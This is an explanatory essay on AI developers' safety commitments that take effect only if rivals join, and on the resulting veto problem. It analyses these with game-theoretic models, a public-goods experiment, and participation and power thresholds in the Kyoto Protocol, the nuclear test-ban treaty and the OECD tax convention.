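# Conditional safety commitments that depend on rivals joining, and the veto problem

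## Promises that bind only if others join

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow or pause its work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On those terms, Anthropic would continue if even one such developer did.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds only if specified other parties make or keep a matching promise. Many treaties work this way, since they enter into force only after enough states ratify them. The condition protects whoever makes the promise from having to hold back while rivals carry on. It also makes some parties pivotal, meaning that the agreement cannot reach the participation it needs without them. The veto problem arises when a pivotal party refuses to join, because the promises of those who were willing then don't take effect. Economists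 have studied this problem mostly in environmental agreements. It became a practical question for AI companies in 2026, when several of their leaders called for a coordinated slowdown.

In its sentence, Anthropic only forecasts its own conduct ("we expect that we would"), which is weaker than a promise, and the forecast presupposes verification systems that nobody has built yet. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, has asked for a firmer commitment when a measure is costly and ineffective for one company alone. It wants the company to commit to the measure on getting assurance that all other frontier labs will take it too, and to explain how it could get that assurance. A company that never explains what would satisfy it can always say its condition is unmet. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went less far than either. When an interviewer at Davos in January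 2026 asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, he answered "I think so", according to a newsletter passage in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

### Conditions about dangers and conditions about rivals

A risk-triggered commitment is also conditional, but it depends on a danger, such as a model passing a capability test, and holds whatever rivals do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, called these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays deployment or further development if they are not ready in time.

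His example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model, regardless of what other companies do.

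Karnofsky counts it as an advantage that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise to add safeguards if models become dangerous. People who expect dangerous models soon think the promise will bring real safeguards soon, while people who never expect them think it will require little beyond testing. A commitment that depends on rivals joining can similarly be accepted by people who disagree about what rivals will do. A company convinced that its competitors will never slow down gives up almost nothing by offering to slow down if they do.

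A purely risk-triggered promise can leave its maker at a disadvantage to rivals who do not comply. Karnofsky saw this and suggested that early voluntary versions contain an "escape clause", which lets a company stop complying if a non-complying rival comes close to building more capable models. Anthropic revised its own risk-triggered policy in February 2026 partly because of the same worry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A conditional commitment creates a similar temptation to conclude that a rival has not really complied.

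The word "conditional" in AI policy often has nothing to do with rivals. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, describes the company's risk-triggered policy as operating on "conditional, or if-then, commitments". It is clearer to reserve the word for promises that depend on rivals. Some proposals combine the two ideas. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested capability limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. These limits are risk triggers, but they also involve rivals, because Pachocki wanted them to be shared and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field would agree to them.

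A condition about rivals can take several forms. Take a developer that offers to stop training larger models:

- All rivals: it stops if every other frontier developer stops.
- One named rival: it stops if its closest competitor stops, whatever the smaller ones do.
- A number: it stops once, say, five developers have signed.
- A share: it stops once the signatories control, say, 80 per cent of the computing power that frontier training uses.
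- A matching level of effort: it cuts back by as much as the others cut back, so the result can settle anywhere between nothing and a full stop.

Anthropic, Hassabis and AI Lab Watch all used the all-rivals form. It is the safest form for the party making the offer, but also the easiest for another party to block. Lower thresholds make blocking harder but let some firms stay out. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" leaves open which developers count, and a party that can decide this later has considerable control over whether its condition is ever met.

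### Four firms that can slow or race

Whether a condition helps depends on what each party would do without it. Suppose that four firms build frontier AI and each must choose to slow or to race. Each firm that slows makes the world somewhat safer, which is worth 2 to every firm, itself included. A firm that slows also loses 5 in revenue and position. If *k* firms slow in total, a firm that slows receives 2*k* − 5 and a firm that races receives 2*k*.

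| Number of other firms that slow | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a firm that slows | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Payoff to a firm that races | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Each firm gets 3 if all four slow and 0 if none do. A firm that slows alone gets −3, and a firm that races while the other three slow gets 6. Whatever the others choose, a firm gets 3 more by racing than by slowing, because it loses 5 by slowing and gets back only 2. This makes racing a dominant strategy.

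A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for all four firms to race, which leaves each with 0 instead of the 3 it would get if all four slowed. A game is called a prisoner's dilemma when the players' dominant strategies together leave all of them worse off than they could have been. The firm in the last column that races and collects 6 is free riding, which means it benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself. The same dilemma appears whenever a firm loses more by slowing than it gains from its own restraint (here, 5 against 2), but less than all four firms together gain from that restraint (5 against 8).

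In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, and prefers not to if they don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions are also true of an assurance game. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would still want to race after all its rivals had stopped.

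Public statements are poor evidence on that point. Anthropic's expectation that it would slow alongside others sounds like an assurance game. But Anthropic also warned of an "enormous" temptation to cheat in secret, since a developer that kept going while everyone else paused might end up ahead, which is the free rider's payoff of 6. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma has an incentive to claim that it would slow if the others did, because it won't have to act on that claim as long as another firm refuses.

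### What the condition changes

Now suppose each firm can make an enforceable promise to slow down only if all four firms make the same promise. If even one firm stays out, the promises lapse, every firm races and every firm gets 0.

If the other three firms have all promised, a firm gets 3 by promising and 0 by refusing. If at least one of the others has refused, it gets 0 either way. Promising is now weakly dominant, because it is never worse than refusing and is better in one case. All four firms promising is a Nash equilibrium, in which each gets 3.

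The condition removes two numbers from the table. It removes the −3 because no firm can end up slowing alone, which makes the promise safe to give. It removes the 6 because a firm that refuses releases the other three from their promises and has nobody left to free ride on, which makes refusal unattractive. This second effect works only if a single refusal ends the whole agreement, so a drafter who simply deletes the veto may bring back free riding.

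In a second equilibrium, nobody promises, because a firm gains nothing by promising alone. More generally, of the sixteen possible combinations of promising and refusing, every one with two or more refusers is an equilibrium, since no single refuser can bring the agreement into force by changing its mind. Everyone gets 0 in these eleven equilibria and 3 in the one where every firm promises.

These bad equilibria look fragile if promising has no downside, because a firm with any hope that the others will promise does better by promising. A small downside makes them more stable. Suppose admitting inspectors and reassuring investors lowers a firm's payoff by 0.6 whether or not the agreement takes effect. Promising is then worthwhile only if the firm thinks there is more than a one in five chance that all three others will promise. That threshold is the 0.6 loss divided by the 3 the firm stands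 to gain. The firms again need some confidence in each other, so the decision to promise has itself become an assurance game.

This result depends heavily on enforcement. If four firms have all promised but can cheat unseen, they are back in the situation of the first table, where keeping the promise yields 3 and secretly racing yields 6. Anthropic thinks enforcement is hard for AI because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

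### One firm with a higher cost

Suppose one firm's cost of slowing rises from 5 to 9, perhaps because it is behind the others and would lose its investors if it stopped. If nothing else changes, full participation gives that firm 8 − 9 = −1, so it refuses. The promises required all four firms, so they lapse, and each firm's payoff returns to 0.

This is the veto problem in its simplest form. The other three firms are still willing to join, but they miss out on 3 each, and the group loses an agreement that would have produced a total of 8 across the four firms. The firm that refuses is a holdout, a party that declines to join, in this case because joining would harm it. Other holdouts refuse in the hope of better terms. This firm values safety exactly as much as the others do but would give up more by joining. It need not be reckless or hostile, or even think that the danger is small.

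The three willing firms could have slowed without the holdout. Each would then have received 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 instead of 0, and the holdout would have received 6. They may resent the holdout's larger payoff, but only the wording of their own promises prevented them from receiving 1.

### When partial restraint is worth nothing

That calculation depends on an additive benefit, which grows with each party that shows restraint. For some dangers, the benefit is weakest-link, meaning restraint is worth something only if every relevant party shows it. Suppose each firm gets 8 if all four slow and nothing if even one races, and each firm's cost is again 5.

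Racing is no longer dominant. If the other three firms slow, a firm gets 3 from slowing and 0 from racing. If any of them races, it gets −5 from slowing and 0 from racing. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, all slow and all race, and no firm has an incentive to free ride. Without an agreement, slowing is worth the risk only if the firm puts the chance that all three others slow above 5/8. If it treats their choices as independent and gives each the same chance of slowing, that chance must be above about 86 per cent. A conditional commitment removes the risk of getting −5, so the firm no longer needs this confidence to commit.

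If one firm's cost is again raised to 9, it would get −1 from full participation, so it refuses and everyone gets 0, as before. The difference appears when the other three consider going ahead without it.

| | All four slow | The three willing firms slow, the holdout races | Nobody slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive benefit: each willing firm | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive benefit: the holdout | −1 | 6 | 0 |
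| Weakest-link benefit: each willing firm | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Weakest-link benefit: the holdout | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Rewording the agreement could remove the veto when the benefit is additive, because the wording created it, but not when the benefit is weakest-link, because there the veto comes from the nature of the danger. In the weakest-link case, three firms that dropped their condition would spend 15 between them and gain no safety, so only changing what the holdout wants or is able to do would help. Even a developer in another country that nobody invited to sign has this kind of veto, since it doesn't depend on the agreement.

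Real dangers from AI probably fall between the weakest-link and additive cases. Karnofsky's weapons example is close to weakest-link, because a determined attacker can use whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards. More time for society to adapt looks additive, at least while the firms that slow down are in the lead. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab alone "accomplishes much less", since it would change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe. Partial restraint can still accomplish something, but in the four-firm example the margin is thin. The three willing firms each gain 6 from their joint restraint and give up 5 to take part. If the holdout's racing destroys more than a sixth of that gain, they do better by racing too.

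Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected the premise that a company needs its rivals to join. In September 2026 he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and he pointed to the "significant liability" that companies already face, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months, and he wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". In the example, this means that slowing has a private benefit. If slowing also saved a firm 4 in expected lawsuits, it would leave the firm 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 better off than racing whatever the others did, and no firm would need a condition. That may well be true of postponing one product, but it is much less obviously true of holding back the development of more capable models, where the firm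 also gives up its place in the race.

Companies have still taken some steps alone. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining a new model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company can slow down to some degree by itself and make the steps that would set it back further conditional on its rivals joining.

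## Participation thresholds: unanimity against free riding

A participation threshold is the number or share of parties that must join before an agreement binds anyone. In the four-firm example the threshold was four, so one firm with a lot to lose from slowing could block the agreement for everyone. Lowering the threshold to three removes that veto, because the other three can go ahead, but it also gives each firm a reason to try to be the one that stays out.

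Economists predict who would join by asking which coalitions are stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors developed the idea in 1983 for cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without having to limit its own sales. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) counts their work among the seminal papers behind today's models of climate agreements.

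### When a group holds together

Write *M*(*s*) for what each member receives when the group has *s* members, and *O*(*s*) for what each outsider receives. The group is stable if two inequalities hold:

- Internal stability: *M*(*s*) ≥ *O*(*s* − 1), so no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: *O*(*s*) ≥ *M*(*s* + 1), so no outsider gains by joining.

A lot depends on what the remaining members do after one leaves. The usual assumption is that they do whatever is best for them as a group. In the four-firm example, a firm that slows loses 5 and gives every firm, including itself, 2. In a group of two, each firm that slows brings the pair only 4, less than the 5 it loses, so both race. In a group of three it brings the group 6, so all three slow.

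| Members | What the members do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Race | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Slow | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Slow | 3 | (none) |

A group of four fails the internal test because a firm that leaves raises its payoff from 3 to 6, as the other three keep slowing. A group of three passes both tests. If a member left, the remaining two would give up and its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. If the outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. So even with no threshold in the text, three firms would slow and the fourth would free ride.

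### Barrett's result

Models of environmental treaties usually let the group choose how much to do, and the stable groups in these models are very small. In Harstad's simplest version, a country that cuts emissions by *x* more than it would have anyway bears a cost of *bx*²/2, and every other country gains *cx*. A group of *m* countries picks the cut that is best for its members jointly, which is *x* = (*m* − 1)*c*/*b*. Each member therefore has to cut more in a larger group.

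The constants *b* and *c* cancel out of the stability test, so both can be set to 1. Each member then cuts by *m* − 1. It gains (*m* − 1)² from the other members' cuts and pays (*m* − 1)²/2 for its own, which leaves (*m* − 1)²/2. If it leaves, the remaining *m* − 1 members scale back to *m* − 2 each, and it collects (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) for nothing. Staying is worthwhile if

(*m* − 1)²/2 ≥ (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2), which simplifies to *m* ≤ 3.

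A member of a group of four gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving. In a group of three, a member gets 2 either way, so it is only just willing to stay. If ten countries share the problem, full cooperation would give each of them 40.5, while the stable group of three gives its members 2 each and the seven outsiders 6 each.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with two models. The first determines the number of signatories, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. The second treats the agreement as an endlessly repeated game in which countries can punish a defector, but only in ways they would not later agree to call off. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation. The result is usually remembered as a dilemma in which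 a self-enforcing agreement either has few members or achieves little. Many countries may sign and stay, but only where they would have done nearly as well without an agreement.

This result assumes that no outside authority can make a country join, that the countries are identical, that there is only one agreement, and that its members neither pay outsiders to join nor penalise them for staying out. The exact limit of three depends on the particular cost and benefit curves, and other curves allow larger groups.

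The most questionable assumption may be that a country which leaves expects everyone else to stay. Harstad describes what happens if countries instead expect that one exit may set off others. A group of five then becomes stable, because the prospect of a wider collapse keeps members in. If one member left, the remaining four would be unstable and would shrink to three. The leaver would then get 6, which is less than the 8 it gets by staying and the 12 it might have hoped for. The next stable sizes are eight, thirteen and twenty.

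Real treaties often have many more than three members. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, noted that the standard model cannot explain the wide membership of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Easier terms are one possible explanation. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, modelled negotiations in which each country sets its own target and gives other members' interests less than full weight. If that weight is *w*, the stability test above becomes *m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*. At half weight, the largest stable agreement has five members instead of three. Each country cuts by the same 2 units as in the smaller group, so the total rises from 6 to 10. Terms that are easier for an agreement's size can therefore increase the total cut, provided there are enough countries left to join.

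With only four firms at the frontier, a stable group of three includes most of them. Their more pressing question is whether to accept three members or require all four.

### Three signatures or four

Suppose the firms write the threshold into their agreement, so that each signatory must slow once three have signed and nobody is bound before that. The payoffs are the same as for the group of three above, so exactly three firms sign, and the total payoff across the four is 3 × 1 + 6 = 9.

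A unanimity rule gives 4 × 3 = 12 if every firm joins and 0 if any firm refuses. Let *p* be the chance that one firm has the high cost of 9 and refuses, and assume for now that at most one does. The two rules then compare as follows.

- Threshold of four: the total is 12 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is 12(1 − *p*).
- Threshold of three: the high-cost firm, if there is one, becomes the outsider. If there is none, one of the ordinary firms does. The total is 9 either way.

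Unanimity does better when 12(1 − *p*) > 9, which means *p* < 1/4. A group that puts the chance of a refusal above one in four should take the lower threshold.

That calculation favours the lower threshold because it ignores the possibility that two firms refuse. Suppose each firm independently has a chance *q* of having the high cost, which would make it unwilling to join. Unanimity needs all four to be willing, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)⁴. The threshold of three also works when exactly one is unwilling, which adds 4*q*(1 − *q*)³. Unanimity is therefore better only if 12(1 − *q*)⁴ exceeds 9[(1 − *q*)⁴ + 4*q*(1 − *q*)³], which simplifies to *q* < 1/13, meaning that each firm is at least about 92 per cent likely to be willing.

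The firms that would slow down, however, prefer unanimity until *p* reaches two thirds. A firm that expects to be a member gets 3(1 − *p*) under unanimity but only 1 under the lower threshold, where much of the group's total of 9 goes to the outsider. When *p* is between one quarter and two thirds, the lower threshold is therefore better for the group but worse for the firms whose consent it needs.

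The figure of 9 also depends on the firms agreeing who stays out. Every firm would like to be the outsider, and if two hold out for that position, only two sign and nobody slows down. Unanimity avoids this contest, but it has a credibility problem. If one ordinary firm refuses, the other three can still get 1 each by dropping the unanimity rule and going ahead with the deal. A firm that expects them to do so will refuse in order to get 6. The threshold of four therefore works only if the other three would really abandon the deal, even though each would gain from going ahead.

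All of this applies to additive benefits. With a weakest-link benefit, a threshold below four is worthless.

### Who sets the threshold

Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) examined how many ratifications a greenhouse agreement should require when countries are unsure of each other's willingness to join. They found that the best threshold was fairly robust to changes in circumstances, which is reassuring for negotiators who have to set it early. They also found that having a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects, whereas in Barrett's models it worsens them.

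A larger group can make the share of refusals more predictable. If each party independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unwilling, everyone is willing 66 per cent of the time in a group of four but only 12 per cent of the time in a group of twenty. At least three quarters are willing about 95 per cent of the time in the smaller group and 99 per cent in the larger one. Adding parties therefore makes a three-quarters threshold more likely to be met, even though unanimity becomes less likely. The AI frontier has too few firms to benefit much from this.

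Negotiators also choose the threshold themselves, knowing roughly what position they will be in once it applies. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this as a game in which countries first agree on a threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally set their policies. In equilibrium they choose a binding threshold, and a partial coalition forms. This explains why, in real negotiations, countries with no intention of signing still agree to a minimum participation rule. The same logic applies in the four-firm example, where the firm that expects to stay out willingly votes for a threshold of three because the rule keeps the other firms in the agreement and gives it a payoff of 6.

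If every country must agree on the participation threshold, a country that hopes to free ride can object to a demanding one. The veto that the threshold was meant to remove then moves to an earlier stage. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, found this pattern among unequal countries. Requiring full participation would be efficient, but in some equilibria the rule lets at least one country free ride, because that country can exploit its bargaining power while the rule is being negotiated. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a worldwide survey of climate delegates, reports preferences consistent with this. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. A small country has little hope of being the one allowed to stay out, so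 it has good reason to want a rule that requires everyone to join.

Inequality can also be a reason to let some parties stay out. Harstad's *Flexible Integration*, written with the European Union in mind, compares rigid cooperation, where all members take part or none do, with flexible cooperation, where each member chooses. Flexibility is better when members differ a lot and each one's choice has little effect on the others. The best mechanism that treats members alike combines two thresholds, a minimum number of participants below which nothing goes ahead and a higher number above which taking part becomes mandatory. The second threshold would stop the last free rider, but only if somebody can compel that member to join. A union with common institutions may be able to do so, but competing companies could not do it through a contract that binds only those who sign.

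Negotiators may be unable to commit their own side, because a parliament or an electorate has to ratify what a government signs. *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, a conference paper that models this with an uncertain pivotal voter, concludes that negotiators facing this uncertainty should set a lower participation threshold and ask for weaker commitments. A chief executive who offers a slowdown subject to approval by a board and investors is in a comparable position.

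### What laboratory groups accepted

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether three parties would reject a profitable deal because a fourth stays outside. They ran the experiment at the University of Amsterdam with 88 people in groups of four, and each group played 20 rounds together.

Every player received 20 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every player in one version and 0.65 in the other, so a player always did better by keeping the points, while the group did best if everyone gave everything. Before contributing, each player said whether they were willing to commit to giving all 20. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a yes from every volunteer. If it formed, its members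 had to contribute all their points and shared a cost of 2 points, while the other players could still contribute any amount.

| | Pot returns 0.4 | Pot returns 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's points if nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| Member of a group of three | 23.3 | 38.3 |
| Outsider who gives nothing to a group of three | 44 | 59 |
| Member of a group of four | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| Smallest group that pays its members | 3 | 2 |
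| How often an organisation formed | 43% | 61% |
| Share of those that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| How often three volunteers accepted | 23% | 37% |
| How often four volunteers accepted | 69% | 91% |

The first version closely resembles the case of the four firms. If players care only about their own points, the theory's sharpest prediction is that an organisation of exactly the smallest profitable size will form and everyone else will free ride. But most of the organisations that formed included all four players. When only three players volunteered, they turned down a profitable organisation 77 per cent of the time in one version and 63 per cent in the other. Groups of four accepted more often with practice, reaching 86 and 93 per cent in the last ten rounds.

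Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to concerns about fairness. Members dislike earning far less than a free rider, and some would rather have no organisation. In the model, this dislike can make unanimity credible, because a potential free rider knows that the others won't go ahead without it if enough of them resent outsiders.

Fairness probably doesn't fully explain the rejections. Any one of three volunteers could block an organisation, so if the votes were independent, the 23 per cent acceptance rate corresponds to each volunteer voting yes about 61 per cent of the time. Rejection also lost volunteers less than the theory implies, because people contributed something even without an organisation. In the first version they contributed 4.2 points on average in such rounds, which works out to earnings of about 22.5 points each, less than a point below what a member of a three-person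 organisation earned. In the second version the gap was about 5 points. And since the same four people met for 20 rounds, a volunteer could vote no in one round to push the holdout into joining in a later one. A firm that has to decide once, with more at stake, may be less willing to vote no.

Having the option to form an organisation still raised contributions. In the first version, average contributions were 10.6 points with the option, against 5.0 in separate groups without it. In the second version the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Failed attempts may also have lowered contributions. When no organisation formed in the second version, players gave 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though the statistical evidence for this gap is weak.

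As a check, the experimenters ran a version with another 52 people in which members could break their promise but suffered a penalty if they did. Players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved similarly. In a later experiment by other researchers, players first voted on the membership requirement and then decided in turn whether to join. Cooperation was very high when the efficient outcome needed every player, but when it needed only some, players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements.

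These acceptance rates change the choice between requiring three signatures and requiring four, because the earlier calculation assumed that three willing firms would go ahead. If firms accepted as rarely as the Amsterdam groups did, the threshold of three would produce an expected total of only 2 to 3.4. Unanimity, even allowing for its own failures, would then be the better rule until the chance of a refusal reached roughly 70 per cent. Students playing for about €24 are a poor guide to how a company's board would act, but a board might mind the outsider's gain even more, because in a race that gain comes partly at the members' expense.

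## Which party can block, and what it can demand

The four firms each counted as one signature. Many real agreements instead give each party a weight, such as its share of emissions, and bind nobody until the signatories' combined weight reaches a threshold. A party can block alone if everyone else's weight adds up to less than the threshold. If an AI agreement needed signatories with 80 per cent of frontier computing power, any developer with more than 20 per cent could stop it. Two developers with 11 per cent each could stop it together, and once one of them had refused, the other could stop it alone.

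### Kyoto's 55 per cent rule

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set greenhouse gas targets for industrialised countries. Under Article 25, it would enter into force 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the protocol belongs, published each country's share of those emissions alongside the text. The answers in this table follow from those shares.

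| | Share of 1990 emissions | Could it block alone at the start? | After the US refused? | After Australia refused too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | No | (refused) | (refused) |
| Russia | 17.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 8.5% | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | 7.4% | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | No | No | No |
| Share the protocol could still do without | | 45.0% | 8.9% | 6.8% |

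At the start no country had a veto. Even the United States and Japan together, with 44.7 per cent, fell just short of one. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the other countries had 63.9 per cent, only 8.9 points more than they needed, which gave Russia a veto. Japan missed having one by about a third of a percentage point. The European Union's fifteen members, with a combined 24.2 per cent, could also have blocked the protocol by refusing together.

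Australia's refusal in June 2002 would have given Japan and Germany a veto each, but both had already ratified, Japan only the day before. A country that ratifies early gives up its power to block, and with it any chance of demanding concessions. By March 2003, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), 105 countries had ratified. That was more than enough countries, but the industrialised ones among them accounted for only 43.9 per cent of emissions. If every industrialised country except the United States, Australia and Russia had joined, the total would have reached just 44.4 per cent, so the protocol could take effect only if Russia ratified or the United States changed its mind.

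### Weight and power

Russia's share of emissions was the same before and after the American refusal, so the share is a poor measure of its power. The Banzhaf index measures a party's power by counting the groups that meet the threshold but would miss it without that party. The party's index is this count divided by the total of all parties' counts.

A simplified version of Kyoto has four blocs: the United States (36.1 per cent), the EU (24.2), Russia (17.4) and all other industrialised countries acting as one (22.3).

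| Group that reaches 55% | Combined share | Members it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|
| US, EU | 60.3% | US, EU |
| US, others | 58.4% | US, others |
| US, EU, Russia | 77.7% | US, EU |
| US, EU, others | 82.6% | US |
| US, Russia, others | 75.8% | US, others |
| EU, Russia, others | 63.9% | EU, Russia, others |
| All four | 100% | None |

The United States appears five times in the last column, the EU and the others three times each, and Russia once, so their indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. If the United States refuses, the only group that can still succeed needs all three of its members, so Russia's index rises from 1/12 to 1/3.

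The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each party is pivotal, meaning that it brings the total up to the threshold, when parties join one at a time in every possible order. With four blocs there are 24 orders. The United States is pivotal in ten, the EU and the bloc of other parties in six each, and Russia in two, which gives the same fractions as before. The two indices often differ in larger cases.

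Both power measures treat every combination or order of parties as equally likely and leave out what the parties want. But the EU and Japan had ratified by mid-2002, which left Russia with far more than a third of the remaining power.

### What Russia obtained

Russia's emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol was very easy to meet. Russia had to keep emissions no higher than their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when its economy shrank after the Soviet collapse. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, count this among the protocol's forms of free riding. But governments agreed the target in 1997, when Russia could not block anything alone, so Russia can't have obtained it by threatening to use the veto it acquired in 2001.

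A concession from November 2001 is better evidence. At a conference in Marrakesh, governments raised the limit on how much carbon absorbed by managed forests Russia could count towards its target, from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes a year. They had agreed on the lower figure that July, and Russia had objected to it. By November the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without Russia. The extra allowance was worth something only if Russia could sell its growing surplus, and the United States, the largest expected buyer, had just left the protocol.

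The best-known concession that Russia supposedly won for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol concerned trade. In May 2004 the EU and Russia settled the terms on which the EU would support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said at the time that the EU had met Russia halfway, that this was bound to help Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005, according to the United Nations.

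Putin's remark and the timing make some link very likely. It is harder to show that the EU gave Russia trade terms it would otherwise have refused in exchange for ratification. The EU had its own commercial reasons for a deal, and Russia promised in return to raise its low domestic gas prices. Russia might also have ratified anyway, since it stood to earn money from its surplus and gain goodwill in Europe. In 2004 it got only the EU's consent to its WTO membership, and it did not join until 2012. Bringing the protocol into force also did not ensure that every member would stay in it, and Canada later withdrew.

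### Forty-four vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no weights. An annex names 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, and all 44 must ratify before the ban takes effect. Each of them has an index of 1/44 and every other country has an index of zero. Nine of the 44 are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
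- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

Putin presented Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as matching the position of the United States, whose Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia remains a signatory and said that it would keep its monitoring stations running and would not test unless the United States did. Russia gave up little by withdrawing, because the ban was not in force. The withdrawal also made little immediate difference to the treaty's prospects, because the treaty already lacked ratifications it needed from eight other states.

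If each of the nine had an 80 per cent chance of ratifying over some period, and they decided independently, the chance that all nine would ratify would be only about 13 per cent. But their decisions are probably linked, since Pakistan watches India, India watches China and China watches the United States. This makes it more likely that several would ratify together, but one refusal can also delay all the states waiting on it, directly or indirectly.

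In 1996 India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote was enough to adopt it. But India was still one of the 44 states that had to ratify the treaty, so it could still stop the treaty from entering into force.

The treaty has achieved a good deal even though it is not in force. Its signatories fund a commission in Vienna that has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories to detect seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. In the twenty-five years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, no country except North Korea announced a nuclear test. The treaty is not the only reason, since the Soviet Union,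 Britain and the United States had already carried out their last tests by 1992. But the commission cannot carry out on-site inspections of a suspected explosion until the missing ratifications bring the treaty into force.

### A veto made of points

Governments can also give one country a veto without naming that country. The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from customers in their territory. In return, countries would give up their own taxes on digital services.

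Article 48 requires 30 ratifications from countries that together hold at least 600 points. Each country's points reflect how many of the affected companies have their parent company there. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and Britain 49, while most countries have none. All countries except the United States hold 513 points together, so the convention cannot enter into force without it, and no other country can block alone. If the United States ratified, China and Ireland would bring the total to 601, but 27 more countries would still have to ratify.

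The United States would have kept its veto even after ratifying, whereas Japan lost its veto under Kyoto once it ratified. Once the two conditions are met, the ratifying countries must hold a second vote on whether and when to start, which again needs 600 points and a majority. After the first five years any party may give notice to withdraw, and the convention ends if a withdrawal leaves the remaining members with fewer than 550 points, as an American exit would.

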